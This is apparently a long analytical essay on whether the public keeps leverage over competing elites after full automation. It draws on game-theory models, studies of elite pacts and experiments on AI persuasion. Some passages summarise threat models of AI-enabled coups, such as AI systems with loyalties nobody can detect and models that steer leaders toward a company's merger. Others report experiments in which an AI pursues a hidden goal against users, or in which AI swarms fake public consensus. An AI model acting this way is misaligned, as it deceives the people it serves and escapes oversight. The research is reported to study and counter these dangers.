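People might keep jobs after automation but have no leverage from striking. Borretti considers an economy in which people work as personal chefs, fitness instructors and craft brewers because customers prefer a human. He argues that nothing would happen if every podcaster in the world went on strike. Medieval peasants, by contrast, grew all the food but were too poor and scattered to act together.

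Von Knebel reports the argument that people without jobs can still commit sabotage, such as cutting a cable or blocking a road to a data center, and that rebels who can't win may still deter a government if putting them down is expensive. But Von Knebel also notes that Libyans owned 15.5 guns per 100 people in 2007, and rebels there still needed NATO air power to help bring down Muammar al-Qaddafi.

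Rivalry slightly improves a saboteur's prospects, because damage too small to worry a united elite might decide a contest between two evenly matched factions. But a faction that wanted to disable its rival's data centers could send its own drones or hackers without worrying that they might turn on it next. Surveillance would also make disruption hard to organize. Borretti expects AI to become so cheap that a government could assign a superhumanly capable intelligence analyst to every person.

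Crowds have swung elite contests from ancient Rome to modern Ukraine, but the guards and soldiers who faced them were human and could hesitate.

### Property

Ordinary people might also own something that a faction needs, such as land, patents or company shares. Shares are the most promising. If two blocs each held 45% of the company that ran a country's machines, the owners of the remaining 10% could decide who controlled it and ask for something in return, because neither bloc could use machines to replace those shares.

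The public's 10% stake would depend on courts and police to enforce it. A faction with an automated army could seize the shares, or issue new ones to itself until that stake was negligible. Its best reason for restraint is that its own title to the machines rests on the same law. That reason is persuasive while factions settle their disputes in court, but much less so once one of them expects to win by force. Even the rich face this risk. Borretti observes that an executive in a distant office has no way to resist if the government nationalizes the factory.

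A legal right to an income, such as a pension, is weaker than a share. Its holders receive something but have nothing to withhold.

### Consumer demand

Companies need customers, so the owners of the machines might want the public to have money. Saint-Paul's *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (2025) models this. In the model, people buy one of each good, starting with necessities and moving up to luxuries, until their money runs out. A different oligarch controls the mass-production technology for each good. That technology used to require skilled staff, whose salaries made them the middle class that bought the luxuries. Once AI replaces the staff, everyone earns the same low wage and the luxury producers lose their customers. They may then favor a basic income, funded by a tax on profits, or a ban on the AI. Producers of necessities sell to everyone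 anyway, so they prefer AI without the tax.

Suppose each worker earns 100, and every good sells for 2 and costs 1 to make. Without a tax, each worker buys 50 goods, and the owner of the sixtieth good sells nothing. He would like a profit tax of one-third, because it would pay for a basic income of 20, just enough for each worker to buy 60 goods. He would then have customers and keep two-thirds of his profit on each sale. The owner of the fortieth good already had customers, so he would simply lose a third of his profit.

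The policy depends on how the owners make decisions. If a luxury producer has the final say, he chooses the basic income, or a ban on AI if the state can't collect enough tax to pay for one. If the owners lobby, each offering the policymaker money for the policy he prefers, the policy with the highest total profit wins. In the example, the tax reduces total profits from 50 per worker to 40, so the owners who would lose from it can outbid those who would gain. Saint-Paul finds that redistribution falls to zero when lobbying sets the tax, even though the owners have opposed interests.

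Demand is a poor source of leverage because the tax that owners pay comes back to them as sales, less the cost of making the goods, so as a group they would do better to keep it. One owner can profit from a basic income only if other owners pay most of the tax. Saint-Paul's workers also still earn wages, whereas after full automation most people's spending would come from transfers that the owners had already agreed to make.

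Customers can still switch between competing sellers, which gives each seller a reason to treat them well. Refusing to buy from any of them is harder, since people need essentials such as food.

### Approval, testimony and conscience

People still give an automated army its orders, and officers, engineers, judges and foreign governments can help or hinder a faction. Some of them care what the public thinks, so public approval may indirectly affect which faction wins. Machines can fake a poll or shape opinion, but they can't supply genuine approval.

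However, this leverage belongs first to the people who carry out a faction's orders. If thirty engineers can shut down a faction's drones, paying them costs much less than pleasing thirty million people, and the faction may eventually replace them with AI. Public approval is therefore worth most to a faction while it still needs many people to carry out its orders.

Foreign governments are harder to bribe or replace. Fearon argues that foreign and domestic election monitors make democracy more secure, because a clear public report of fraud helps people protest together. He quotes the political scientist Samuel Huntington's observation that by 1990 the world would accept a first election in a democratizing country only if competent outside observers had watched it. But a self-sufficient automated state would have less to fear from foreign disapproval.

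Election monitoring also provides some evidence of how much witnesses matter. Fearon cites a study by Hyde of Armenia's 2003 presidential election, in which observers went to polling stations more or less at random. In the first round, the incumbent received almost 6% less of the vote on average at the stations they visited. If the difference reflects fraud that observers prevented, the presence of a few people was enough to reduce a cheating faction's vote.

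Most other information would lose its value. Rulers have depended on citizens, officials and spies to learn what is happening in their own countries, and von Knebel considers poor information a key weakness of autocracies that AI could fix. Sworn testimony might keep its value in courts that insisted on a human witness, and might become more valuable if fake recordings made other evidence doubtful, but a faction could still obtain it by threats.

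Some members of the elite may also want to be admired or to do right. In the European Center for Populism Studies interview *Professor Przeworski*, Przeworski calls being able to choose who governs an extraordinarily strong value. The rich and powerful may share it. Fearon is more skeptical, noting that liberal thinkers since Locke have declined to rely on virtuous rulers, and that intense competition can convince almost any faction that it is right to keep the other side out of power. Rivalry could therefore weaken the elite's conscience when the public most needed it.

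The public could still offer or withhold sincere admiration, which a leader can't compel and which flattery from his own machines may not replace. But admiration alone doesn't help a faction win. A leader who wants it may spend money on the public, while a rival who doesn't can spend the same amount on defeating him.

### Which assets are worth most

The table ranks the assets by how likely they are to give the public leverage after full automation. The order is a matter of judgment, especially in the middle.

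| Asset | Main weakness | Does it depend on rules that factions accept? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | A faction can rig the count or cancel the election | Yes |
| Shares and other property | A faction can seize or dilute them | Yes |
| Approval that sways officers, engineers, courts or foreign states | Paying or replacing the intermediaries may be cheaper | Partly |
| Information and testimony | Machines gather most information more cheaply | Mostly, where courts or election observers use it |
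| Disruption and sabotage | Machines can do more damage at less risk | No |
| Consumer demand | The owners supply the money | No, but it depends on transfers |
| Admiration and conscience | They don't help a faction win | No |
| Work and military service | Machines do both, by assumption | No |

The strongest assets the public could offer, such as votes and shares, depend on rules. They help a faction because its rivals accept an election result or a shareholder register as settling who has won. As long as they do, 1% of the vote can decide a contest, and extra drones can't replace it. Assets that don't depend on rules are weak, because a faction prepared to fight can do without them or get the same help from machines.

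Public leverage would then depend on each faction expecting to do at least as well by following the rules as by fighting. Fearon's formula suggests that this is most likely when a fight would be ruinous for both sides, and when the faction that usually wins elections would probably also win a fight. A popular faction with few weapons would be in the most danger, because its rival would have the most to gain from ignoring the vote.

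## When factions outbid each other and when they collude

Rivals who agree to offer the public nothing keep more for themselves, but each may gain by breaking the agreement. Whether it lasts depends on how large that gain is and how the others would respond.

### A pact to offer nothing

Suppose that two factions share a prize of 100 in each period, such as a year or the time between two elections. If they collude, each takes 50 and the public gets nothing. Either faction can break the pact by offering the public 5. The public then supports that faction, which takes the whole prize for one period and keeps 95. After that, the factions bid openly, and the winner of each period gives the public 40 and keeps 60. Each faction wins half the time, so each averages 30 per period.

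A faction that breaks the pact gains 45 once and then loses 20 in every later period. Let d again be the weight that a faction gives to the next period compared with this one. The pact holds if

d ≥ (95 − 50)/(95 − 30), or about 0.69.

If a period lasts four years, a faction is patient enough when it values a reward next year at roughly 91% of the same reward now. A large party or company could easily be that patient. A politician who may not be around for the next contest is less likely to keep the pact. If he values the next period at 0.9 of the current one but sees a one-in-four chance of being out of politics by then, his effective d is 0.675, and he would break the pact.

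With four factions, each gets 25 under the pact and averages 15 in open bidding, while breaking the pact still yields 95. The figure rises to (95 − 25)/(95 − 15) = 0.875. The last two rows of the table go back to two factions and change how much the public receives after the pact collapses.

| Case | Each faction's share under the pact | Reward for breaking it | Each faction's average in open bidding | Public's share in open bidding | Lowest d at which the pact holds |
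|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factions | 50 | 95 | 30 | 40 | 0.69 |
| Four factions | 25 | 95 | 15 | 40 | 0.875 |
| Two factions that would bid fiercely | 50 | 95 | 10 | 80 | 0.53 |
| Two factions that would bid weakly | 50 | 95 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 |

The public would gain the most if factions bid fiercely for its support, but the prospect of fierce bidding also makes a pact not to compete easiest to keep, because each faction expects to concede more in an open contest. Honest elections and well-informed voters strengthen the public's position when factions compete, but they also give the factions more reason to collude.

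These figures apply only if the factions never renew the pact after a breach. In practice they would be tempted to renew it, since both do better under it. If they bid for three periods before renewing, the pact would hold only at a d of about 0.86 or more. If they renewed after two periods, it could not hold at all, because the cheater would lose at most 40 after gaining 45. Factions that forgive quickly would therefore collude less reliably, and the public might receive its concessions in short bursts.

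### Secrecy and shifting strength

Collusion between companies often fails because one of them can cut its price for a large customer without the others noticing. A concession to the public is harder to hide, because millions of people have to hear of it before they can respond. If the rival faction also hears of it and can match it before the contest is over, the cheater gets its average of 30 straight away instead of 95. That is less than the 50 it gets by keeping to the pact, so the pact holds however impatient the factions are. The Roman tribune Livius Drusus, acting for the Senate, outbid the reformer he opposed, which suggests how quickly a rival can respond.

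Payments to a few marginal districts are easier to conceal. The loser may blame bad luck the first time and realize only after a second defeat that its rival cheated. In that case the cheater takes 95 twice, and the pact holds only if d is at least 0.83. Secrecy therefore makes cheating more likely, but the cheating it encourages benefits a small group.

Changes in strength can break a pact even if everybody can see everything. Suppose the two factions have agreed on a 60–40 split but would each average 30 in open bidding. The faction with 40 needs a d of at least 0.85 to stay in the pact, up from 0.69 with equal shares. At 70–30, the faction with 30 would always break the pact, since it would get just as much from bidding.

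A pact with unequal shares can hold if the shares match the factions' strength. If the weaker faction would average 15 in open bidding and the stronger one 45, both will keep to a 60–40 split in the stronger one's favor as long as d is at least about 0.7. The pact breaks when the factions' relative strength shifts but their agreed shares stay the same. Rapid progress in AI could cause many such shifts, so the public may have its best chance of winning concessions while the factions are renegotiating.

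### Pacts among real elites

John Higley and Michael Burton, who study how elites affect the stability of governments, call a deliberate bargain between warring elite factions an elite settlement. One of their cases is Colombia, where the Liberal and Conservative parties ended years of violence with the National Front agreement. For sixteen years from 1958, the parties took turns holding the presidency and divided public offices equally.

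This came close to the 50–50 pact in the example, but it did benefit the public by curbing party warfare that had killed a great many Colombians. Higley and Burton see such settlements as a route to stable democracy. A pact that replaces fighting can therefore leave ordinary people better off even if it removes most of their choice at elections. Full automation would reduce this benefit if the factions' machines could fight each other without endangering many people.

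Rivals can also agree on one matter and compete on the rest, as leading AI companies did when they signed a voluntary accord on internal controls in September 2026.

A pact is harder to keep when one party already rules. Magaloni (2008) explains why in *Credible Power-Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule*, using a game between a dictator and a potential rival. The rival first decides whether to stay loyal or build his own organization, for example by making allies in the army. The dictator then decides whether to offer him anything, and the rival decides whether to rebel.

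A loyal rival has no means of rebelling, so the dictator gives him nothing. A rival with an organization may be impossible to buy off. Suppose office is worth 100, a rebellion costs 10 and succeeds half the time, and the rival's organization lets him hold territory worth 20. Rebelling is worth 40 to him and holding back is worth 20. A payment of 10 raises both figures equally, so he still rebels after taking the money.

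Magaloni's solution is a ruling party that controls appointments and that its members expect to last. Loyal members can then count on later promotions that the dictator can't easily take away. Among autocracies between 1950 and 2000, those run by parties outlasted military ones. Among party regimes, pacts lasted longer under a single party, where the public had no other party to vote for, than where other parties could compete.

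The political scientist Milan Svolik, partly in work with Carles Boix, emphasizes that the threat of rebellion by a ruler's allies makes power-sharing possible. On their account, institutions such as councils and legislatures help the allies see whether the ruler is keeping to the deal, but this knowledge is useful only if they could rebel. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, accepts that insiders must be able to punish a ruler who grabs power, and argues that sharing power widely can make this harder.

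Insiders from different institutions and social groups struggle to agree on when to act and who should rule afterwards. A weak faction may side with the dictator because it expects its stronger allies to betray it once he has gone. The stronger factions don't trust the weak one either, because they know he can win it over with small concessions. Kaire quotes the former Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid, who recalled that his power grew once the regime admitted new political forces, because the old guard could see that he had other options.

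Kaire built a measure of how easily insiders could act together in 204 autocracies between 1946 and 2017. It combines signs of how much power they held, such as an independent legislature, with signs of division, such as a split military command. Nobody can directly observe insiders' ability to act together, so the measure's accuracy depends on how well those signs reflect it.

Increasing the number of factions has two opposite effects. Four factions are less likely than two to keep a pact against the public, but they are also less likely to unite against one of their own that is about to win everything.

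### Machines that monitor and enforce pacts

AI could make it easier for rivals to cooperate. In his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson (2025) considers whether competition could force the leaders of a few AI companies and states to hand control to AI systems against their own interests. He thinks they could probably prevent it, because few people would have to agree, they would deal with each other repeatedly, and AI could help them coordinate.

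Davidson's remark was about how the leaders might keep control for themselves, but the same circumstances would help leaders who wanted to avoid bidding for public support. These circumstances would also raise d, because institutions that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose from a breach than politicians who expect to leave office soon.

Davidson also made the strongest case he could for the opposite view. Pride and ideology might keep leaders from accepting a deal that would benefit them all. Each country's AI would need to inspect the code and training data of the other's to trust its promises, and neither country would allow this for fear of revealing secrets. The strongest commitments might require leaders to put their armed forces under an AI's control. Davidson found some of this persuasive but still expected power to be concentrated enough to make coordination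 easier.

These obstacles would matter much more for a pact on weapons than for one on concessions, because a government can hide how it trained a military system but can't secretly offer a basic income to the whole population. AI powers could therefore find it easier to agree not to compete for public support than to agree not to threaten each other.

Hadshar went further in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, suggesting that AI systems might be able to permanently enforce a deal in which several powers divide the world's resources. She was not sure that this would be technically possible.

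In the two-faction example, each faction could deposit 45 with a system that automatically gives the deposit to the other faction if the depositor breaks the pact. Cheating would then earn no more than keeping the pact, even for a faction that cared nothing about the future. With four factions, each deposit would have to be 70.

Hadshar also thinks AI tools could help large numbers of people coordinate and push for their interests, although people planning a coup could use the same tools. Better coordination would help the public only if people still had something worth withholding, such as votes that the factions respect.

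### A prize that the first winner keeps

So far, a faction that loses one contest can compete in the next. Suppose instead that the first faction to take the whole prize keeps it permanently. A faction that breaks the pact with a concession of 5 then gets 95 in this period and 100 in every later one, compared with 50 per period under the pact. The pact cannot hold, however patient the factions are, because a faction does better in every period by breaking it, and the loser can never bid again, so open bidding is no longer a threat.

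The factions would then compete fiercely for public support, but the public might gain little. If d is 0.9, permanent control is worth 1,000, or ten times the prize for one period. Either faction would promise the public several hundred in return for that control, but the winner would have no reason to keep its promise. The public could count only on what it had already received in a form that the winner couldn't take back.

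Advance payments have to come from what the factions already own. If each of the two factions has an income of 50 a period and spends all of it on the public before the deciding contest, the public receives 100 once. At the same d, receiving 40 in every period of open bidding would have been worth 400. A faction could pay more by borrowing, but lenders face the same risk as the public, since a permanent winner could refuse to repay them.

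The winning faction can take back most payments. Exceptions include medical treatment that people have already had and savings held in a country the winner cannot reach. A house is less secure, and a company share or a new legal right depends entirely on a government that the winner will control.

A faction may still keep the pact if it is not sure of winning. Suppose breaking the pact leads to either permanent victory or permanent defeat. If we ignore the small concession, the gamble is worthwhile only if the faction's chance of winning is above 50%, or above 71% if the struggle would permanently destroy 30% of the prize. Evenly matched factions could therefore keep a pact for a long time.

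The danger of a struggle would grow once one faction expected to fall behind. A faction with a 55% chance of winning now and a 40% chance next year would do better to act now if the struggle would destroy little. Public support could be valuable then if it raised the faction's chances, but the faction might not have time to give the public anything in return.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. A faction that doesn't know whether it will win has a reason to insure itself against losing, and that reason weakens as its lead grows. Concessions to the public should follow the same pattern, so people would have to secure them while the outcome was still uncertain, when most of them could probably still withhold their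 labor too.

### Whether rivals keep pace

A contest needs several factions that remain strong enough to compete. Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, models how a group of rivals might come to be evenly matched or dominated by a few. Each player builds up a stock of power, which could be money for lobbying or an army. Power decays without upkeep, and building it quickly costs disproportionately more. The players then compete for a prize worth 1, and player i wins with probability

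e^(λxᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(λxⱼ),

where x is a player's power and λ measures how strongly power affects the result. With λ at 4, a player who has half a unit more power than a single opponent wins about 88% of the time.

Extra power is most useful to players who are closely matched, so two nearly equal rivals keep building power and neither gets far ahead. A player who is far behind gains too little from catching up and lets its power decay. The outcome depends on where the players start. In an example with three players, two close rivals push each other to build more power, and the third ends up with none.

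Equality becomes harder to maintain as the number of players grows. If N players are equally strong, a little more power raises a player's chance of winning at a rate of λ(N − 1)/N². With λ at 4, the rate is 1 for two players and 0.75 for four. If the upkeep is 0.5 per unit of power, six players can remain equal, but with seven the rate drops to 0.49, below the upkeep, and equality collapses. Papazyan concludes that only a dictatorship or a narrow oligarchy can be stable in a large society, unless something outside the contest intervenes.

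All of these results still hold if Papazyan's players divide the prize by agreement. The players still build up power, presumably because a stronger player can demand a larger share. So if factions agree on how to split the gains but not on how much power each may hold, their pact could collapse when one of them pulls ahead.

The model is less informative about what the public would get. In it, a dictator holds more power when there are more powerless people, since each of them has a tiny chance of winning, but he cannot make concessions to them. Weaker players also cannot form a coalition against the leader, which is what they would most want to do. Papazyan has not yet fitted the model to data.

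The conclusions also assume that players care little about the distant future. If they are patient enough, the only stable outcome is for all of them to hold as much power as possible. Papazyan regards this case as uninformative, but it could apply to companies and states that expect to last. Papazyan also cites a bargaining model by Jeon and Hwang in which dictatorship is unstable when players are farsighted. Patience may therefore keep several factions in the contest, though it also helps them collude.

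### When one faction wins outright

Hadshar's profile of the problem gives several reasons why powerful people might fail to stop a single group from taking control, even though most of them would lose by it. AI progress could be too fast for them to react. Competition could fill the news with so much false or confusing information that they don't understand what is happening, and the group in the lead could deliberately hide its actions. People in authority could also remove safeguards that had become inconvenient.

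She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which has an early lead when the US government puts all AI development under a council. Apex holds only three of the nine seats, but it supplies the systems the council uses for security and advice. When the president wants to block a merger between Apex and a competitor, models produced for the council forecast economic collapse, and he gives up. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear persuasive arguments for the merger. The other members never turn to the public for help because they don't realize they are losing.

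A leading faction could also pay its rivals not to oppose it. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Hadshar describes AI-powered organizations that give other powerful groups what they want in exchange for being left alone. This would probably be cheaper than competing for the support of millions of people. A rival that accepts may not realize until too late that the payments will stop once the leader no longer needs its cooperation.

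A faction could also win through a single institution. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three main dangers: AI workforces that are loyal only to an institution's leader, AI systems with loyalties that nobody else can detect, and exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities. Each would let a few people act without persuading many others to help. Hadshar points out that even without these advantages, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

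None of this is certain. Hadshar allows that progress could slow and let other developers catch up, or that changes in how companies build AI could put equally powerful systems in more hands. She also notes that controlling one government is far from controlling everything that matters.

Foreign rivals might still put pressure on a faction that had won outright at home. Hadshar told Qureshi that Nazi Germany fell because other powers conquered it, and that the Soviet Union was visibly competing with countries that did better. A single world power would face no such competition.

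Winning factions often split, and a split could start the bidding again. Russia's business magnates were rivals for most of the 1990s, but after 2000 Vladimir Putin brought them under control, and they were no longer independent enough to seek public support. A ruler in a fully automated state could go further. He would not need deputies to command soldiers or run ministries, so a deputy who fell out with him might control nothing to use against him. The public would then have no one to support, even if many people at the top privately wanted him gone.

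## Winning support by persuasion instead of concessions

When two factions both need a majority and fail to collude, each can win support by making concessions or by changing what people want. If persuasion takes fewer resources, the public can decide which faction wins without receiving any concessions.

### An elite with no rival

Nadav Kunievsky of the University of Chicago models persuasion in *Polarization by Design*. In each period, a ruling elite prefers one of two policies, and its preference may change between periods. It can enact its preferred policy only if at least half the public supports it. Public opinion stays the same unless the elite pays to move it. The cost is convex, so each additional point costs more than the last. If the cost is proportional to the square of the shift, moving 20% of the public costs four times as much as moving 10%.

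An elite with no rival never moves opinion away from an even split, and often moves it closer. Suppose that a policy is worth 1 to the elite, that k is 10, and that 60% of people support what the elite wants now. There is an even chance that it will want the opposite next period and have to pay 0.1 to bring support down to 50%, so if it waits, it expects to pay 0.05. It does better to lower support for its own policy to about 57% now, which costs 0.011 and cuts the expected later cost to 0.022. A divided public protects the elite if its preferences change, because a small shift in opinion is enough to change the majority. Kunievsky shows that the elite moves toward an even split faster as persuasion gets cheaper.

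He leaves open how the elite changes minds. His list of methods includes rewards for supporters as well as propaganda and schooling, so some of the cost of persuasion could be concessions. Suppose a faction needs another 10 points of support and can buy each point with benefits worth 0.04. At k = 100, persuasion is cheaper only for the first 2 points, so the faction buys the other 8 and the public receives 0.32. At k = 10, persuasion is cheaper for all 10, and the public receives nothing. The faction makes concessions only to people who would cost more to persuade, and there are fewer of them as persuasion gets cheaper.

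### Two elites that take turns

Kunievsky then adds a second elite that always wants the opposite policy and governs in alternate periods. An evenly split public now helps the next ruler, who can choose a policy without spending anything on persuasion. The current ruler may prefer to build a majority so large that its rival won't spend enough to reverse it. The rival will spend no more than the policy is worth to it. If that value is 1, the majority is safe once it exceeds 50% by 1/√k.

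| k | Cost of moving 10% of the public | Distance from 50% that deters a reversal | Smallest safe majority | Cost of building it from 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 82% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 100% | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.00 | None | – |

When persuasion gets cheaper, a safe majority costs more in total, even though each point of support costs less, because the rival can also persuade more cheaply and only a larger majority will deter it. Suppose that keeping the policy in place for another period is worth 0.75 to the ruler, after allowing for delay and for the chance that the ruler will want a different policy by then. The ruler would build a safe majority when the persuasion cost k is 100, find it only just worthwhile at k = 10, and give up at k = 4. Below 4, even unanimous support isn't safe. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests,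 the elites likewise tend to keep large majorities in place when persuasion is expensive. When it is cheap, opinion drifts to an even split because neither elite can deter the other.

Voters can usually expect the best offers in a close contest. In this model, they are also easiest to persuade then, so an even split need not bring them concessions.

The model assumes that only the ruling elite can move opinion in its turn, so the two elites never campaign at the same time. It also assumes that majority rule always binds, so an elite without a majority can't act. Anyone who replies that elite rivalry preserves popular leverage has to show that a faction whose machines do its fighting would accept majority rule, perhaps because elections settle disputes that would be ruinous to fight over. Easy persuasion could make majority rule more acceptable, since a faction that expects to produce a majority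 whenever it needs one has less reason to cancel elections. Elections might then be more likely to survive but less useful to voters.

### How persuasive AI is

Kunievsky doesn't estimate k, but recent experiments suggest that AI has lowered it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a nonpolitical topic. Online workers who served as persuaders could earn a £10 bonus, and the other human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters,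 who included four world champions, chose the issues and researched them in advance.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion, compared with the control group | Points by which AI beat them |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
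| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI beat the coached debaters even though they had practiced against it and seen what it would have written in their place. No individual persuader outperformed the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed minds more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that the other side had made things up. A faction that wanted votes would therefore lose little by promising benefits it did not intend to deliver.

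In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on political behavior.

Evidence from elections is more mixed. The American Enterprise Institute's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 Americans chatted for about six minutes with an AI that favored Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points. These results don't show that chatbots would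 swing a real election by as much. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to a Nature Asia press release (2025), and a real campaign can't pay millions of voters to talk to a chatbot. David Rand, one of the researchers, says that getting people to engage with the chatbots at all is a high bar, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

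### How long the effects last

Most of the persuasive effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36–42% of the effect remained after one month.

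Some effects fade even faster. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) had Democrats chat for five minutes with an AI about how Republicans think. They felt warmer toward Republicans afterwards, but most of the change was gone a week later.

Fading persuasion weakens the case for safe majorities in Kunievsky's model, which assumes that opinions stay the same at no cost. If persuaded people drift back to their earlier views, a ruler would have to keep paying to hold an 82% majority, and a rival could wait for it to shrink. But a faction that only needs to win an election can campaign in the last few weeks, so the effect only has to last until people vote. The faction would then have to persuade people again before the next election, which AI makes cheap. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would have a more lasting effect.

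### Rival campaigns

If two campaigns have equally good AI, their persuasion might cancel out. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) raises this as one reason why AI might make little difference to public opinion. The public would benefit if this happened, because voters who heard equally persuasive cases would have more reason to compare what each side was offering. A concession could then again be the easiest way for a faction to gain an edge.

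Experiments on debate give this some support. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Reading two AIs argue opposite sides raised the share of correct answers from 41% to 58%, while talking to a single AI that argued for one answer didn't help. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar experiment with claims about COVID-19. Among people with mainstream beliefs, accuracy rose from 64% to 71% after a debate and fell from 63% to 56% after advice from one AI.

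These questions had right answers, and Carro and colleagues limited each AI to 100 words per turn, so neither side could gain an advantage by saying more. In a real contest, one faction may have better AI or reach more people. Even if both have the same access to AI, Hackenburg and colleagues point out, the companies that build the systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. After full automation, such a company may be one of the factions.

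Economic theory also suggests that competition can bring out the truth. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes earlier results in which several persuaders with different aims end up revealing everything they know, provided that their interests meet certain mathematical conditions. But factions that had agreed to offer the public nothing would share an interest in keeping quiet about what they could afford. They might expose each other's lies about everything else without mentioning that a larger basic income was possible.

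### Wary voters and AI advisers

People may also learn to discount what AI tells them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports experiments with 3,208 Americans, some of whom were warned that chatbots can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the AI's effect on their political views by about 48%. It did not significantly reduce their general trust in AI, so they seem to have become more careful about persuasion in particular. Knowing that a message comes from AI is apparently not enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI labels have not been found to make messages less persuasive.

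An AI adviser that watches the conversation may help more. In *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), 120 people made decisions such as whom to hire or where to invest, with help from an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. The AI achieved its hidden goal 65% of the time. This fell to 30% when a second, less capable AI read the conversation and privately warned the user. The adviser also raised false alarms, which made people somewhat less likely to follow an honest AI's good advice.

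*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain from an experiment in which alerts during the conversation reduced the share of manipulative recommendations that people followed from 72% to 54%. Eighty percent of participants did not flag a single instance of manipulation themselves. The paper also cites evidence that people stop paying attention to warnings they see repeatedly.

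Neither experiment involved politics, and in both the researchers chose advisers that were on the user's side. In a fully automated country, the advisers would run on machines that some faction controls. Rivalry could help, since each faction would be willing to supply an adviser that exposes the other's tricks. But people would need to consult both, and many would probably use only the one they already trusted.

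### Fabricated crowds

A faction can also invent supporters. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn about coordinated groups of AI agents that join online communities, imitate how people behave there and create the appearance of consensus. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tests a small version of this. One AI tries to persuade a person and a second AI, and the second AI appears to be won over, which puts pressure on the person to agree.

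Governments and campaigns already use parts of this method. The University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?* describes accounts linked to a China-based operation that used AI to write polarizing posts for both sides of the political divide. Large, independent AI swarms are still emerging, according to *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of Mali and Ethiopia. The study predicts that the most immediate threat will combine AI's scale with people who understand the local culture and are trusted there.

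Fake supporters can't replace real voters in an honest election if officials check who is voting. They are more useful where others judge a faction's support by appearances. An officer deciding whether to obey an order, or a foreign government deciding whom to recognize, may see only polls, petitions and posts. Public approval might therefore give people little leverage over a faction that could fake it.

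Fake crowds could also keep real people from organizing. Many fake accounts posting that they are satisfied could convince the cheated citizen in Fearon's model that nobody would join her protest.

Rival factions have a reason to expose each other's fake supporters, and Hackenburg and colleagues expect online services to tighten their identity checks as AI improves. Tighter checks would make real support easier to recognize, but a faction that controlled them could shut out its opponents' supporters by classifying them as machines.

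## Why elites have extended the vote

Elites have often extended the vote to people without it. Britain's Parliament did so in 1832, 1867 and 1884, when only a minority of men could elect its members. If rivalry among elites was enough to cause these reforms, it might have the same effect after full automation. The record is much less reassuring if elites gave way because they feared a revolt. Besides the need for soldiers, scholars have proposed four main explanations, which have different implications for a public that can neither strike nor fight.

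### Fear of revolution

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites gave poor people the vote because the poor would not have believed a promise of future payments. In their model, a rich minority rules, and the poor majority can overthrow it only in some periods, for instance when a depression brings people onto the streets. The rich can buy peace in those periods by taxing themselves, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. The vote solves this commitment problem by letting the poor majority set the tax rate every year.

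Suppose that the rich can pay at most 10 a year, that a revolution would be worth 60 more to the poor than the status quo, and that people value next year's money at 0.9 of this year's. Let q be the chance that the poor are able to revolt in any given year. If the rich pay only in those years, the poor can expect 10 now and 0.9 × q × 10/(1 − 0.9) later, or 10 + 90q. If q is 0.2, the total is 28, which is less than 60, so only the vote, worth 100, will prevent a revolution. If q is 0.7, the total is 73, and the rich can keep power by paying.

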